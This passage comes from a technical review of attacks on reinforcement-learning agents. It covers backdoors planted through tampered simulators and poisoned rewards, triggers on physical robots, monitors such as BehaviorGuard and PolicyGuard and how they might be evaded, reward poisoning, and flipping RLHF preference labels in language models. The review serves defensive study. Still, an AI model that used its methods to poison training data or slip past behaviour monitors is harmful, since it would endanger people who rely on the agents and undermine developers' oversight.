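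The size of the false reward needed depends on the task, so a fixed amount that works in one task may be too small in another. In the lane, keeping leads to 9 units of later return and swerving leads to none, so the false reward for a swerve has to exceed the false reward for keeping by more than 9. *SleeperNets* (2024) introduced an attack that alters rewards after a stretch of training experience is complete, by amounts that depend on that experience. On Highway Merge, a simulated driving task, the poisoned agents kept between 98.6% and 99.7% of the normal return. However, the attacker needs deep access, which according to Rathbun and colleagues often means running malware that can reach the training machine's memory.

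### A tampered simulator

Daze, an attack that Rathbun and colleagues published in 2026, requires no access to rewards. The attacker supplies only the simulator. Many robotics simulators take in an action and return the next state, while the user's own code calculates the reward, so the simulator's developer can neither see nor change it.

The tampered simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out, and the agent continues as if nothing had happened. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while. The user's code then calculates the correct reward for the resulting bad driving.

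Swerving at the trigger has a value of 10, the same as normal driving, because the attack cancels the swerve and the simulated car stays in its lane. Ignoring the trigger has a value of at most (10 + 9 + 0 − 10)/4 = 2.25, the average of the four Q-values, and less if the random actions continue. The agent therefore learns to swerve at the trigger without ever experiencing the effect of swerving there, and on a real road the swerve would not be cancelled.

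Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the tampered simulator always takes the target action at the trigger and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never optimal, which holds for almost any task worth training an agent on. Real training only approximates the best policy, so they also compared Daze with three earlier attacks. One of these, Q-Incept (2025), reads the rewards to find which actions led to high returns. The robot simulations used MuJoCo, a common physics simulator.

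| Attack | Access to rewards | Success in four Atari games | Normal return in those games, relative to a clean agent | Success in three robot simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Reads and changes them | 88.2–98.6% | 68–104% | 20.3–65.5% |
| SleeperNets | Reads and changes them | 100% | 84–125% | 0–7.5% |
| Q-Incept | Reads and changes them | 99.2–100% | 73–115% | Not tested |
| Daze | None | 97.6–99.9% | 94–126% | 92.4–98.5% |

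The trigger appeared in 0.3% of training steps in the games and 1% in the robot simulations. Daze also randomises the steps after the agent disobeys a trigger. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, these steps made up another 2% of training, so the attack affected about 3% of all steps. Daze reduced normal return in the robot simulations by at most about 6%.

The last column is only weak evidence that attacks on rewards fail in robotics, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to agents that output continuous values, such as a steering angle, and suggest that the attacks might work better with a better adaptation.

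High success rates are also less common outside such comparisons. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,664 combinations of tasks, attacks and training add-ons that help a network to keep learning. When the attacker planted the backdoor in an agent that had already finished training, average attack success in robotic tasks was only 17.8% without any add-ons. Most add-ons weakened the backdoors, but often reduced normal performance too. Weight clipping, which limits the size of the network's weights, cut attack success by an average of 17.46% and normal performance by 20.19%. One add-on, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), raised attack success in the robotic tasks to 32.6% and also improved normal performance. Combining several add-ons raised attack success to 41.8%. An engineer who uses SAM or such a combination to improve training could therefore make a backdoor more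 reliable without knowing it was there.

### Backdoors in physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues transferred their poisoned policies to real robots, which they believe no one had done before. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. When the trigger was present, the robot accelerated, hardly turned and crashed. In the other, a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply left and dropped it. The success rates, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from simulation, while the evidence from the physical robots is recorded runs. The real rooms were also nearly identical to the simulated ones. The demonstrations show that a backdoor can survive the move to hardware, but not how often it would on a street.

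In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured a backdoor's success on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that navigated by camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which changed the camera image but not the LiDAR readings. Because these readings depend on where the robot is, the policy sees the same patch with different distances each time, and a backdoor tied to one exact combination may not activate.

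They dealt with this by training the agent on a varied family of patches, added at the moments that most influenced learning. With 5% of training steps altered, the robot carried out the attacker's behaviour in 83.5% of trials. Without the patch, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean agent. At the same poisoning rate, TrojDRL reached 34.5% attack success and SleeperNets 21.3%. Using a single fixed patch instead of the varied family cut the new attack's success to 43.4%. Altering 15% of the steps instead of 5% raised the attack's success to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the patch, a loss that an owner might notice.

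The paper describes an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but the method also changes the training procedure by adding an update that pushes the policy directly towards the target action. The results therefore apply best to a contractor who trains the robot for someone else, and less well to an outsider who inserts a few bad records into the data.

### Triggers without a patch

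An attacker in a shared environment can use their own behaviour as the trigger. In BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on two-player contests, the victim plays normally until its opponent makes a particular sequence of moves, then tries to lose as fast as possible. The attacker builds one policy that wins and another that fails, then trains a single network to imitate the failing policy after the trigger and the winning policy otherwise. The opponent's moves therefore activate a planted weakness, unlike the humanoid opponents that collapsed in front of their victims, which exploited an accidental one. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the trigger cut the victims' win rates from 48.7% to 18.3% in one contest and from 49.9% to 18.8% in another. On a road, a car ahead could deliver the trigger by braking in a set rhythm, which would leave no suspicious object as evidence.

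An attack on one cooperating agent can spread to the others. In tests, MARNet, a backdoor for teams, lowered one team's win rate from 99.1% to 21.9%. In another attack, SCAB, the attacker supplies an agent that others train with and plants the backdoor through legitimate interactions, without altering observations or rewards.

A trigger can also be a relation between successive observations that each look normal. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, planted one in an agent that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The trigger was a pattern of differences between consecutive values over four to six jobs, so a customer could activate it by submitting the right series of ordinary requests. The agent then scheduled badly for three to seven steps, a duration the attacker had fixed in advance, before returning to normal.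 Attack success averaged 97.5%, and the agent kept 97.8% of its normal performance. The agent needs a memory to recognise such a pattern, and the researchers limited both the trigger and the attack to at most ten steps because longer ones are harder for the network to remember.

### Why an ordinary test misses the backdoor

Suppose the car in the lane has a backdoor, and the trigger appears with probability p at each step. The car swerves when it sees the trigger and keeps its lane otherwise. Its expected return V satisfies

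V = p × (−10) + (1 − p) × (1 + 0.9V)

so V = (1 − 11p)/(0.1 + 0.9p). At p = 0.001 this is 9.8, against 10 for a clean agent. Yet the chance of ending up in the ditch within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Discounting hides most of these crashes because they come late, so simply counting them would be far more informative.

Even a larger drop may go unnoticed when scores vary widely. In the Atari comparison, clean Pacman agents averaged 629 points with a standard deviation of 237. The TrojDRL agents averaged 428 without the trigger, about a third lower but still within one standard deviation of the clean average.

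Setting p to 0.001 also favours the tester, because it assumes that the trigger turns up by itself. An attacker can withhold the trigger during testing, when p is 0 and the return is 10, then place it in front of the car on a chosen day, when p is 1 and the return is −10. More test drives help only if the trigger can appear in them. With state-specific poisoning, p is the frequency of roundabouts, which a tester can raise by choosing the route.

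### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

Older defences often try to reconstruct the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues tested one, Neural Cleanse, on their Breakout agents. It recovered something close to the patch when the attack had a single target action, but failed when the patch caused random actions. It also searches for a pattern in a single image, so it isn't suited to a trigger like a braking rhythm. Two defences from 2026 monitor the agent's behaviour instead of looking for the trigger.

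BehaviorGuard compares the agent's action probabilities with their averages in runs known to be clean. Yu and colleagues found that backdoors shift these probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present. BehaviorGuard's AUROC for detecting backdoors in Atari agents was above 0.90. The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. BehaviorGuard also intervenes while the agent is running. With the trigger present, it raised the average Breakout score from 33 to 518 and the MARNet team's win rate from 21.9% to 96.9%. The undefended Breakout agent averaged 445 without the trigger.

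The way it intervenes would be a problem for a car. By default, it waits for five unusual steps in a row and then replaces the agent's action half the time, but a single swerve out of the lane would put the car in the ditch before the second step. The replacement is the most common action at the same point in earlier clean runs, whatever the current situation. That may suit a game that always begins the same way, but the right steering angle 500 steps into one drive has no bearing on the right angle 500 steps into another.

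*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores every step by how unfamiliar its combination of state and action is, using a statistical model trained on 20,000 episodes of the agent's behaviour in a clean environment. The average AUROC was 0.856 for triggers in the image and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves. The defence also worked when the attacker stored the bad behaviour in a separate program that took over at the trigger. Several defences designed to find traces in the learned policy did no better than guessing against this attack.

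PolicyGuard caught 75% of the steps triggered by Q-Incept in Pong and raised a false alarm on about 10% of normal ones. If one step in 1,000 contains the trigger, 10,000 steps produce seven or eight correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless, so an engineer would have to raise the alarm threshold and miss more attacks, or find a milder response than stopping.

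Both defences assume that triggered behaviour looks different from normal behaviour, so an attacker might try to hide the difference. Guo and Huang tested this in two contests by choosing bad actions that their own model rated as familiar. The backdoor took hold only after the attacker altered more than 40% of the training data, and by then normal performance had dropped noticeably. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one way of evading the monitor. Yu and colleagues leave to future work attackers who deliberately minimise the shift in action probabilities.

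### Searching for the trigger before release

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for the trigger in a simulator. It tries sequences of opponent moves, or patches in different parts of an image, and concentrates on those that lower the agent's reward. It needs neither the agent's weights nor clean data. In simulated contests between humanoid robots, it found a working trigger in 99.7% of attempts, against 60.9% for an earlier method, PolicyCleanse. For a mobile-network controller whose backdoors rarely responded to their trigger, the figures were 73.5% and 12.1%. It reported no triggers in clean agents.

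When the agent later meets a move resembling a known trigger, the method plans a few steps ahead and picks a better action. This raised the win rate of the backdoored humanoid from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean agent's 47.0%. With four-legged robots, it recovered less than PolicyCleanse (31.3% against 40.3%).

The search can find a trigger only if that trigger is among the things it can try, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare ones. The trigger must also cause visible harm. A backdoor that sends a car past a chosen address and makes the trip slightly longer would hardly lower the reward. A defender can set the search to look for other outcomes, but would have to think of those outcomes first.

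Comparisons between defences from different papers need caution. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance of another defence, SHINE, even after exchanging emails with its first author. BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard, however, report good results for it. All three 2026 defences were tested in games or simulators, not on a physical robot, and their main experiments do not include the Daze attack.

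Daze would be a particularly hard test, because the defender may not have a clean environment. BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard both learn what is normal from clean runs, but runs in the tampered simulator would include triggered steps. The search could also be misled, because whenever the simulator itself shows the trigger, it cancels the harmful action, so the reward doesn't fall. A second simulator from an unrelated supplier would help with both problems.

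Someone who controls the training can look for other signs. Ma and colleagues measured the sharpness of the loss, which is how quickly the training error rises when the weights change slightly. Under backdoor attacks, sharpness varied over a range more than seven times as wide as in normal training, and they propose this as a warning sign. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, either open-source or built in-house. Even then, the tampering could be hard to spot. Engineers routinely add random disturbances to simulators to prepare agents for the real world, and an attacker can hide the trigger and the random actions among them.

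## Availability: preventing an agent from learning its task

An attacker who only wants to put a self-driving car out of service can spoil its behaviour everywhere, whereas a backdoor attacker has to keep the car driving well until the trigger appears. Untargeted poisoning makes training fail in any way that works, while target-policy poisoning teaches the agent a policy the attacker has chosen, such as standing still at every green light. Demontis and colleagues count both as availability violations, although some would dispute the second, since an agent with a forced policy still functions. Nine of the ten availability attacks in their catalogue force a target policy.

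### The two objectives

An untargeted attacker supplies false rewards r̂ in place of the true rewards r, and the agent learns a policy π̂ from them. The attacker solves

minimise R(π̂, E) over r̂, within the attacker's budget

where R(π̂, E) is again the expected return in the normal environment, counted in true rewards.

A target-policy attacker has a particular policy πᵀ in mind and looks for the smallest change that makes it the best one:

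minimise ‖r̂ − r‖ + ‖P̂ − P‖ over r̂ and P̂, subject to Q̂(s, πᵀ(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + m for every state s and every other action a

P is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and P̂ is the attacker's altered version. Q̂ is the value of taking an action in the altered environment and then following πᵀ. The margin m matters because a real learner only estimates these values and could settle on either action if they were tied. If the attacker can change only the rewards, P̂ equals P.

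In the lane example, an attacker could change the reward for keeping to the lane from +1 to −1. Driving on forever would then return −10, and the best available return would be 0, which the car could get by standing still or by turning off. This is enough for an untargeted attacker, but one who wants the car to stand still must also slightly lower the reward for turning, to break the tie.

### What a forced policy costs in the lane

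Suppose the attacker instead raises the reward for stopping from 0 to 1 + m. A car that stops at every step then gets a return of 10 × (1 + m), or 10 + 10m. Keeping for one step and stopping from then on gives 1 + 0.9 × (10 + 10m), or 10 + 9m. This is m less, so raising the reward for stopping by just over 1 is enough to make standing still optimal.

A swerve ends the drive, so its single reward x has to exceed the total discounted reward the car would get by driving on. Driving one more step and then swerving returns 1 + 0.9x, and an immediate swerve beats that by m when x = 10 + 10m. The true reward for swerving is −10, so the attacker has to add 20 + 10m, which is just over 20 when m is small.

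An attacker who can change other rewards has cheaper options:

| What the attacker may change | Standing still | Swerving at once |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward for the target action | Just over 1 | Just over 20 |
| Only the rewards for the other actions | Just over 1 in total | Just over 13 in total |
| Every reward, each by at most the same amount | Just over 0.5 each | Just over 5 each |

The 13 in the second row is the sum of 2 subtracted from keeping, 1 from stopping and 10 from turning. A car that loses slightly more than 1 at every step would lose more than 10 by driving forever, so crashing immediately becomes the better choice.

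On all three measures, disabling this car takes at most a tenth of the change needed to make it crash. This is because the attacker has to overcome the rewards the designer chose for this example, which value a needless stop almost as highly as driving on but penalise swerving heavily. If the penalty for swerving were 1 instead of 10, the first-row figure for swerving would fall from 20 to 11. If blocking the road carried a penalty of 5, the figure for standing still would rise to 6. A dangerous habit that the reward barely penalises, such as following the car in front a little too closely, could take as little change to teach as stopping. So a threat model can't assume that crashes take a large change to cause just because they are serious.

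Altered transitions alone cannot make standing still optimal in this lane, because keeping going earns an immediate reward of 1 regardless of what happens next, while stopping forever earns nothing. They could have more effect if the −10 came from landing in the ditch rather than from swerving. If a tampered simulator then made the car skid into the ditch on a fraction q of its attempts to keep going, each attempt would be worth 1 − 11q on average. This is negative when q exceeds 1/11, so the agent would do better to stop or turn off.

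### Altered images and flipped rewards

The earliest training-time attack in the survey by Demontis and colleagues changed the agent's observations rather than its rewards. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN agent while it was learning Pong. They first trained their own agent to lose by rewarding it with the negative of the score. As the victim learned, they altered the pixels it saw so that the losing agent's choice appeared to be the best action. They had no access to the victim's weights, so they worked from a replica. This was good enough because more than 70% of the changes that misled one network also misled a second one.

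Without the attack, the victim took about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to reach a 51% win rate. Under attack, its score soon fell below that of an unattacked agent and it kept losing. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), which discusses the same attack, reports that the two reward curves separated at 12 epochs. The attackers kept altering images for the whole run, so the losses reflect both what the agent had learned and the altered images it was seeing as it played. Testing the trained agent on clean images would show how much of the damage was permanent.

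Of those ten attacks, only the one that flips the sign of the reward is untargeted. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) tested it in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* on a 20 × 20 grid, where the agent had to get past obstacles to one of several goals 20 to 25 steps away. The agent earned a reward only for reaching a goal, and the attacker flipped each reward with probability p. In the main experiments, the attack began after 1,000 episodes (attempts at the task), when the agent already had a working policy.

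Performance collapsed within a few episodes. At p = 0.3, some agents that occasionally explored with random actions partly recovered, while an agent that never explored did not. Agents that explored a lot lost the most performance. Above p = 0.4, every policy failed.

Flipping a share p of the rewards leaves an average of 1 − 2p times the true reward, which is positive as long as p is below 0.5, so an agent that averaged over enough visits would keep going to the goal. The agents in the experiment instead moved their estimate an eighth of the way towards each new result. If a goal is worth 1, six flipped rewards in a row lower the estimate for the final step from 1 to slightly below zero. The agent then starts to avoid the goal and misses the unflipped rewards that would have corrected the estimate.

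The same mechanism explains why the most aggressive attack needed the fewest flips. Once an agent stops reaching the goal, the attacker has no rewards left to flip. At p = 0.3, preventing some of the agents from learning the task took more than 1,000 flips. At p = 0.7, fewer than 400 were enough, and flipping every reward took about half that many.

Majadas and colleagues also tried starting the agent with purely random actions and gradually reducing its exploration over 5,000 episodes. The agent withstood attack rates below 0.3 even when the flips began in the first episode, but at 0.5 and above it never learned its task. They tested one simple learning algorithm on small grids, so these thresholds are unlikely to apply to a driving agent.

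### Teaching the agent a chosen policy

When an agent learns from a stored dataset, an attacker has time to work out the best set of false rewards in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), a survey, describes such an attack, published by Ma and colleagues in 2019. The attacker has the whole dataset, knows the learning algorithm, and changes the rewards as little as possible. In one example, the attacker altered each reward only slightly, yet the resulting policy drove a simulated vehicle to a position the attacker had picked.

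Rakhsha and Radanovic (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, studied changes to rewards and to transitions, both for an agent that plans in the poisoned environment and for one that learns there by trial and error. They derived upper and lower bounds on the attacker's cost and concluded that, under mild conditions, the attacker can easily teach any target policy. Those conditions can fail, as in the lane example, where altering transitions alone cannot produce a stationary car.

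An earlier version of that work, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), notes that the problem is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, where a teacher leads a learner to a chosen result. Modified rewards in a training pipeline are not suspicious in themselves, because engineers also change rewards for legitimate reasons. In reward shaping, they add rewards that speed up learning without changing the best policy, a restriction that a poisoner ignores.

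Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found two thresholds for the largest change an attacker can make to the reward at any single step. The attack is impossible if this maximum is below the lower threshold and feasible if it is above the upper one. The third row of the table above uses the same kind of limit. For an attacker who fixes all the false rewards in advance, the threshold is 0.5 for standing still and 5 for swerving.

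Feasible attacks can still be slow. Zhang and colleagues compared non-adaptive attackers, whose false rewards depend only on what the agent just did, with adaptive attackers, who also take into account what the agent has learned so far. Under mild conditions, an adaptive attacker needs a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while a non-adaptive one needs exponentially many. Whether an attack finishes within the training run can therefore depend on whether the attacker can read the agent's current estimates, so a threat model should list this access separately from the ability to change rewards.

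An attacker without that knowledge may be able to gather some of it. Demontis and colleagues describe a black-box attack on a series of independent learners, in which the attacker first estimates how the environment works and then uses the estimate to choose false rewards. A company that trains one agent after another in the same environment would give such an attacker time to make that estimate.

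### Genuine rewards at the wrong time

Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered an attacker who can delay rewards but cannot forge them. For example, a car's software on a test track may compute the reward from camera images and position data in a separate task that must wait for processor time. An attacker who controls the scheduling can delay the result so that the learner credits it to a later action. Sarkar and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could read the learner's memory but not write to it.

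If the car in the lane alternates between keeping and stopping, its rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. An attacker who delays each reward by one step makes the learner receive 1 after every stop and 0 after every keep. The reward values are all genuine, and their total hardly changes.

They tested two versions of the attack on DQN agents playing Pong and Breakout. In one, the attacker could shuffle or drop rewards, subject to a maximum delay. In the other, the rewards carried secure time stamps, so the attacker had to preserve their order and could only drop them or shift them later. Both versions were highly effective, and the time stamps did little to help. When the aim was just a low score, even naive delays worked. Making the agent take particular actions in particular states was harder, though the attacks often succeeded. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the attacker can only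 deliver rewards the environment has produced, so in the lane example no delay can make a swerve appear to earn more than 1.

Their formal objective for the untargeted attack also shows how easily a measure can miss a loss of availability, because it scores the agent's learned actions by their Q-values under honest training. In the lane example, a car that has learned to stop at every step would score 9 out of 10, because the Q-value is calculated as if the car drives on afterwards. Its actual return would be 0.

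### When rewards are cheap to poison

An attacker who raises the reward for stopping has to keep adding false reward for as long as the car stands still. At 1.1 per step, that comes to 1,100 units over 1,000 steps of training. An attacker who instead lowers the rewards for all other actions has nothing left to change once the agent has learned to stop, because the agent no longer takes those actions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turned this observation into an exact test of which target policies an attacker can install with little total change to the rewards.

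The test applies to linear Markov decision processes. In these, a list of numbers called features describes each action in each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. An attacker then can't always change one reward in isolation, because actions with similar features have similar rewards. The test looks for false weights that meet three conditions:

- In every state the target policy visits, the target action beats every alternative by a margin.
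- The rewards for the target actions stay exactly as they were.
- The weights stay within their normal size.

Standard software can find the largest possible margin efficiently. If it is positive, the attacker can succeed against any learner whose mistakes become rarer over time. The total change required grows more slowly than the number of training episodes, so the average change per episode shrinks towards zero. If the margin is zero or negative, the problem is "intrinsically robust", and a successful attack requires a total change that grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a learner with no defences.

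Robustness can arise if the car in the lane has a fifth action, crawling, whose features lie exactly halfway between those of keeping and stopping. Whatever weights the attacker chooses, the value of crawling is the average of the other two values and can never be higher than both, so the attacker cannot easily teach the car to crawl. Standing still remains as easy to teach as before, so robustness against one target policy does not imply robustness against others. It also does not protect against an untargeted attacker, who can accept whichever failure is easiest to cause.

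Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the predictions in three simulated control tasks. The target policies made a running robot go backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay at a right angle instead of upright. Because the tasks are not linear, the researchers first trained a model to find features that made them approximately linear. The victim learned the target behaviour in 97–100% of cases where the test predicted vulnerability, and the attack failed in 88–93% of cases where the test predicted robustness.

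Those predictions are good, but they concern the learned features. The same task was classified as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others, depending on which features the model found, and the paper warns that the result may not hold for the original task. A "robust" result from a single run therefore applies to only one representation of the problem.

The test assumes an attacker who knows the environment. The paper also gives a two-stage attack for an attacker who has to estimate the environment, which works under further assumptions about the learner and the states it visits. The total tampering grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes, so 16 times as many episodes require about eight times as much tampering. Other attacks may still work if this one fails its feasibility checks.

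### Flipped human preferences

Language models often learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. In a common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from a stored set of comparisons without a separate reward model. An attacker who can edit that set can swap the "better" and "worse" labels.

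Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out which preference labels an attacker would flip to install a target policy. They studied a simplified policy, called log-linear, in which a weighted sum of features determines how likely each response is. Flipping a label then shifts the training gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) by an amount that doesn't depend on the current policy. The attacker therefore needs a small set of flips whose shifts add up to the required total. Each shift has a length of at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method, so a target that requires a total shift of length g takes at least g/(2β) flips.

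In a test on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the attack flipped 7 of 50 labels, or 14%. The poisoned policy differed from one trained on clean labels by 0.224 on the paper's measure, about 19 times the poisoned policy's distance from the target policy. In a larger test, the attack flipped 10 of 401 comparisons, about 2.5%.

These percentages don't show how much of a real preference dataset an attacker would have to corrupt. The researchers built each target by flipping a known set of labels and checked whether their methods could recover that set, so they knew a solution of that size existed. An attacker aiming for a particular harmful behaviour wouldn't know that such a set exists. The model was also far simpler than a full language model, where the effect of a flip changes during training. Yang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on attackers who add comparisons instead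 of flipping labels. In that work, the number of added comparisons needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

### Signs of poisoning, and of ordinary failure

Untargeted poisoning usually shows in the learning curve, the plot of return against training time. The curve stays flat or, as in the grid experiment, collapses soon after the attack begins. Target-policy poisoning, however, can produce a curve that looks excellent. If the attacker raises the reward for stopping to 1.1, the stationary car has a recorded return of 11, while a car that drives perfectly gets only 10 under the original reward. A team that monitors the recorded return will think training went very well until someone checks the car's behavior.

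Learning curves can look the same without an attack. Too little exploration or a badly chosen learning rate can stall an agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that settle in states where a sensor error reports a high reward. Majadas and colleagues compared attacked agents with healthy ones, but not with agents that had failed by accident, so their results don't show that a collapsing curve is a sign of an attack.

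A better check is to recompute the rewards from the logged states and actions on a separate machine. In the example, this gives a return of 0 instead of the recorded 11. A mismatch proves that something changed the rewards, but the cause could be a bug rather than an attack. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish them. The attacker in the grid experiment interfered only at goals, and a random fault would probably be less selective. The comparison has to be step by step, because delayed rewards can add up to the right total.

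If the rewards match, the cause may be the learning settings, a poorly designed reward, or tampering elsewhere. This check would miss the Pong attack, which altered only images. Retraining with the same settings on a clean copy of the pipeline, from several random starting points, is slower but can detect more kinds of tampering. If the agent fails there too, it probably has an ordinary problem. If the simulator may have been tampered with, the clean copy needs one from another source.

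Preference labels are harder to check because no formula gives the right answer. A developer can have people relabel a random sample, but if ten of 401 comparisons were flipped, a sample of 40 has only about a two in three chance of including any of them. A flipped label that did appear in the sample would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

### What the defences guarantee

The simplest defences filter out suspicious rewards. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, tested one in a simulated radio network where an agent controlled the transmitter and a signal-reflecting panel. The attacker waited until the agent was performing well, then flipped or shrank its rewards, and the agent settled on a poor policy. The defence limited every reward to a fixed range and discarded any that were too far from the recent average. Under attack, the agent performed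 better and more consistently with the defence than without it, and the defence added almost no computation.

This defence comes with no guarantee, and it relies on an initial batch of rewards that the attacker has not touched. It could also backfire in a task like the lane. If the car has mostly kept to the lane or stopped, equally often, its rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a filter set at two standard deviations accepts anything from −0.5 to 1.5. The filter therefore accepts the forged reward of 1.1 for stopping but rejects the true reward of −10 for swerving, even after clipping to the paper's minimum of −2, so the agent never learns to avoid the ditch.

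Another approach is to have the agent choose at random among highly rewarded options instead of always taking the best. Everitt and colleagues found that this partly limits the damage under some assumptions. In the lane, a car that picks at random between the two best-looking actions would keep half the time and stop half the time. Its true return would be 5 with or without the stopping attack, whereas an agent that always takes the apparent best action would get 0 under attack and 10 otherwise. Everitt and colleagues had better results from giving the agent richer data, such as demonstrations from which it can infer the reward. This can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensor errors, but an attacker may be able to tamper with the demonstrations too.

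Stronger guarantees depend on a limit to what the attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot force a policy on the agent if every change to a reward stays below their lower threshold, but someone has to enforce that limit. Clipping rewards to their legitimate range does not enforce it. In the lane example, that range runs from −10 to 1, so an attacker can still change the reward for keeping by 11, and a change of just over 1 is enough for the attack to succeed. Tashman and Cherkaoui rate provably robust training methods as very computationally demanding and difficult to integrate.

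For preference data, Yang and colleagues give conditions under which no set of K label flips can reach a given target. A dataset that fails the conditions may still be safe. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers a stronger attacker, who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it. The learner can't query the same label twice, but it is given an upper limit on the total number of flips. A developer who buys labels from an outside company would have to estimate that limit, perhaps from the number of labels any one worker can submit.

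## Availability: stopping or delaying an agent already in use

An attacker can put a self-driving car out of service without tampering with its training. Latency attacks slow a working agent down or drain its energy, and denial of action makes it stop acting or ignore instructions. Both belong in the grid's empty cell for availability at test time. Demontis and colleagues reported no demonstrated slowdown attack on reinforcement learning in that cell.

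Later work has made that statement partly out of date. Researchers have slowed down coding agents built on language models trained partly by reinforcement learning. The evidence for conventional driving policies is still indirect. Attacks have slowed the kind of perception software that would supply such a policy's input, and have frozen robot controllers trained by imitation.

### How an input makes a model work harder

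In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use more time and energy. In language models, they often increased both about 30-fold. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) reports that they increased the response time of Microsoft Azure's translator by a factor of 6,000, and Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, report that it rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image models was much weaker. In a later study, researchers measured at most about 3% more energy use in the image classifiers they tested, and could not reproduce the original results.

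Translation models are easier to slow down because more of their computation depends on the input. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until they produce an end marker, so an input that delays the marker makes the translation take longer. In a later attack called NMTSloth, changing a single character or token raised computing time on an ordinary processor by 85% to 3,153%. Such slowdowns were possible because models allowed outputs far longer than a typical translation. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens.

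An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compares them and discards duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. If it has to compare every pair, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes need about 50 million. An attacker can slow this step by adding a pattern to the image that produces thousands of phantom boxes. Gu and colleagues call the general mechanism "intermediate-work amplification", in which the input is no larger than usual but some stage inside the system has to process far more boxes, tokens or steps.

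*Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) strengthened an attack of this kind. On the small version of YOLOv5, a popular detector, suppression time rose from 0.8 to 5.2 milliseconds, an increase of 550%. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites this work as showing that sponge attacks extend to reinforcement learning. Schoof and colleagues attacked four sizes of YOLOv5 using driving images, and these detectors learn from labelled pictures, without rewards. Their paper mentions self-driving cars only as an application where slow detection could be dangerous.

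### When a slower model becomes a failed system

A car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels 15 metres on its old decision if the next one arrives a second late. The 550% increase is almost harmless by comparison, because the detector's total time rose from 9.5 to 14.2 milliseconds, and the car travels 7 centimetres in the extra 4.7 milliseconds.

Gu and colleagues give a simple model of the difference. Suppose the whole system normally takes time T, and the attacked stage accounts for a share f of it. If the attack makes that stage A times slower, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

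1 + f(A − 1)

and misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

A system that needs 20 milliseconds per camera frame and has 33 available falls behind if an attack adds more than 13 milliseconds. If the attacked stage normally takes 5% of the processing time, the attacker has to make it more than 14 times slower. If it takes half the time, a factor of 2.3 is enough. These figures apply when the stages run one after another and nothing else changes.

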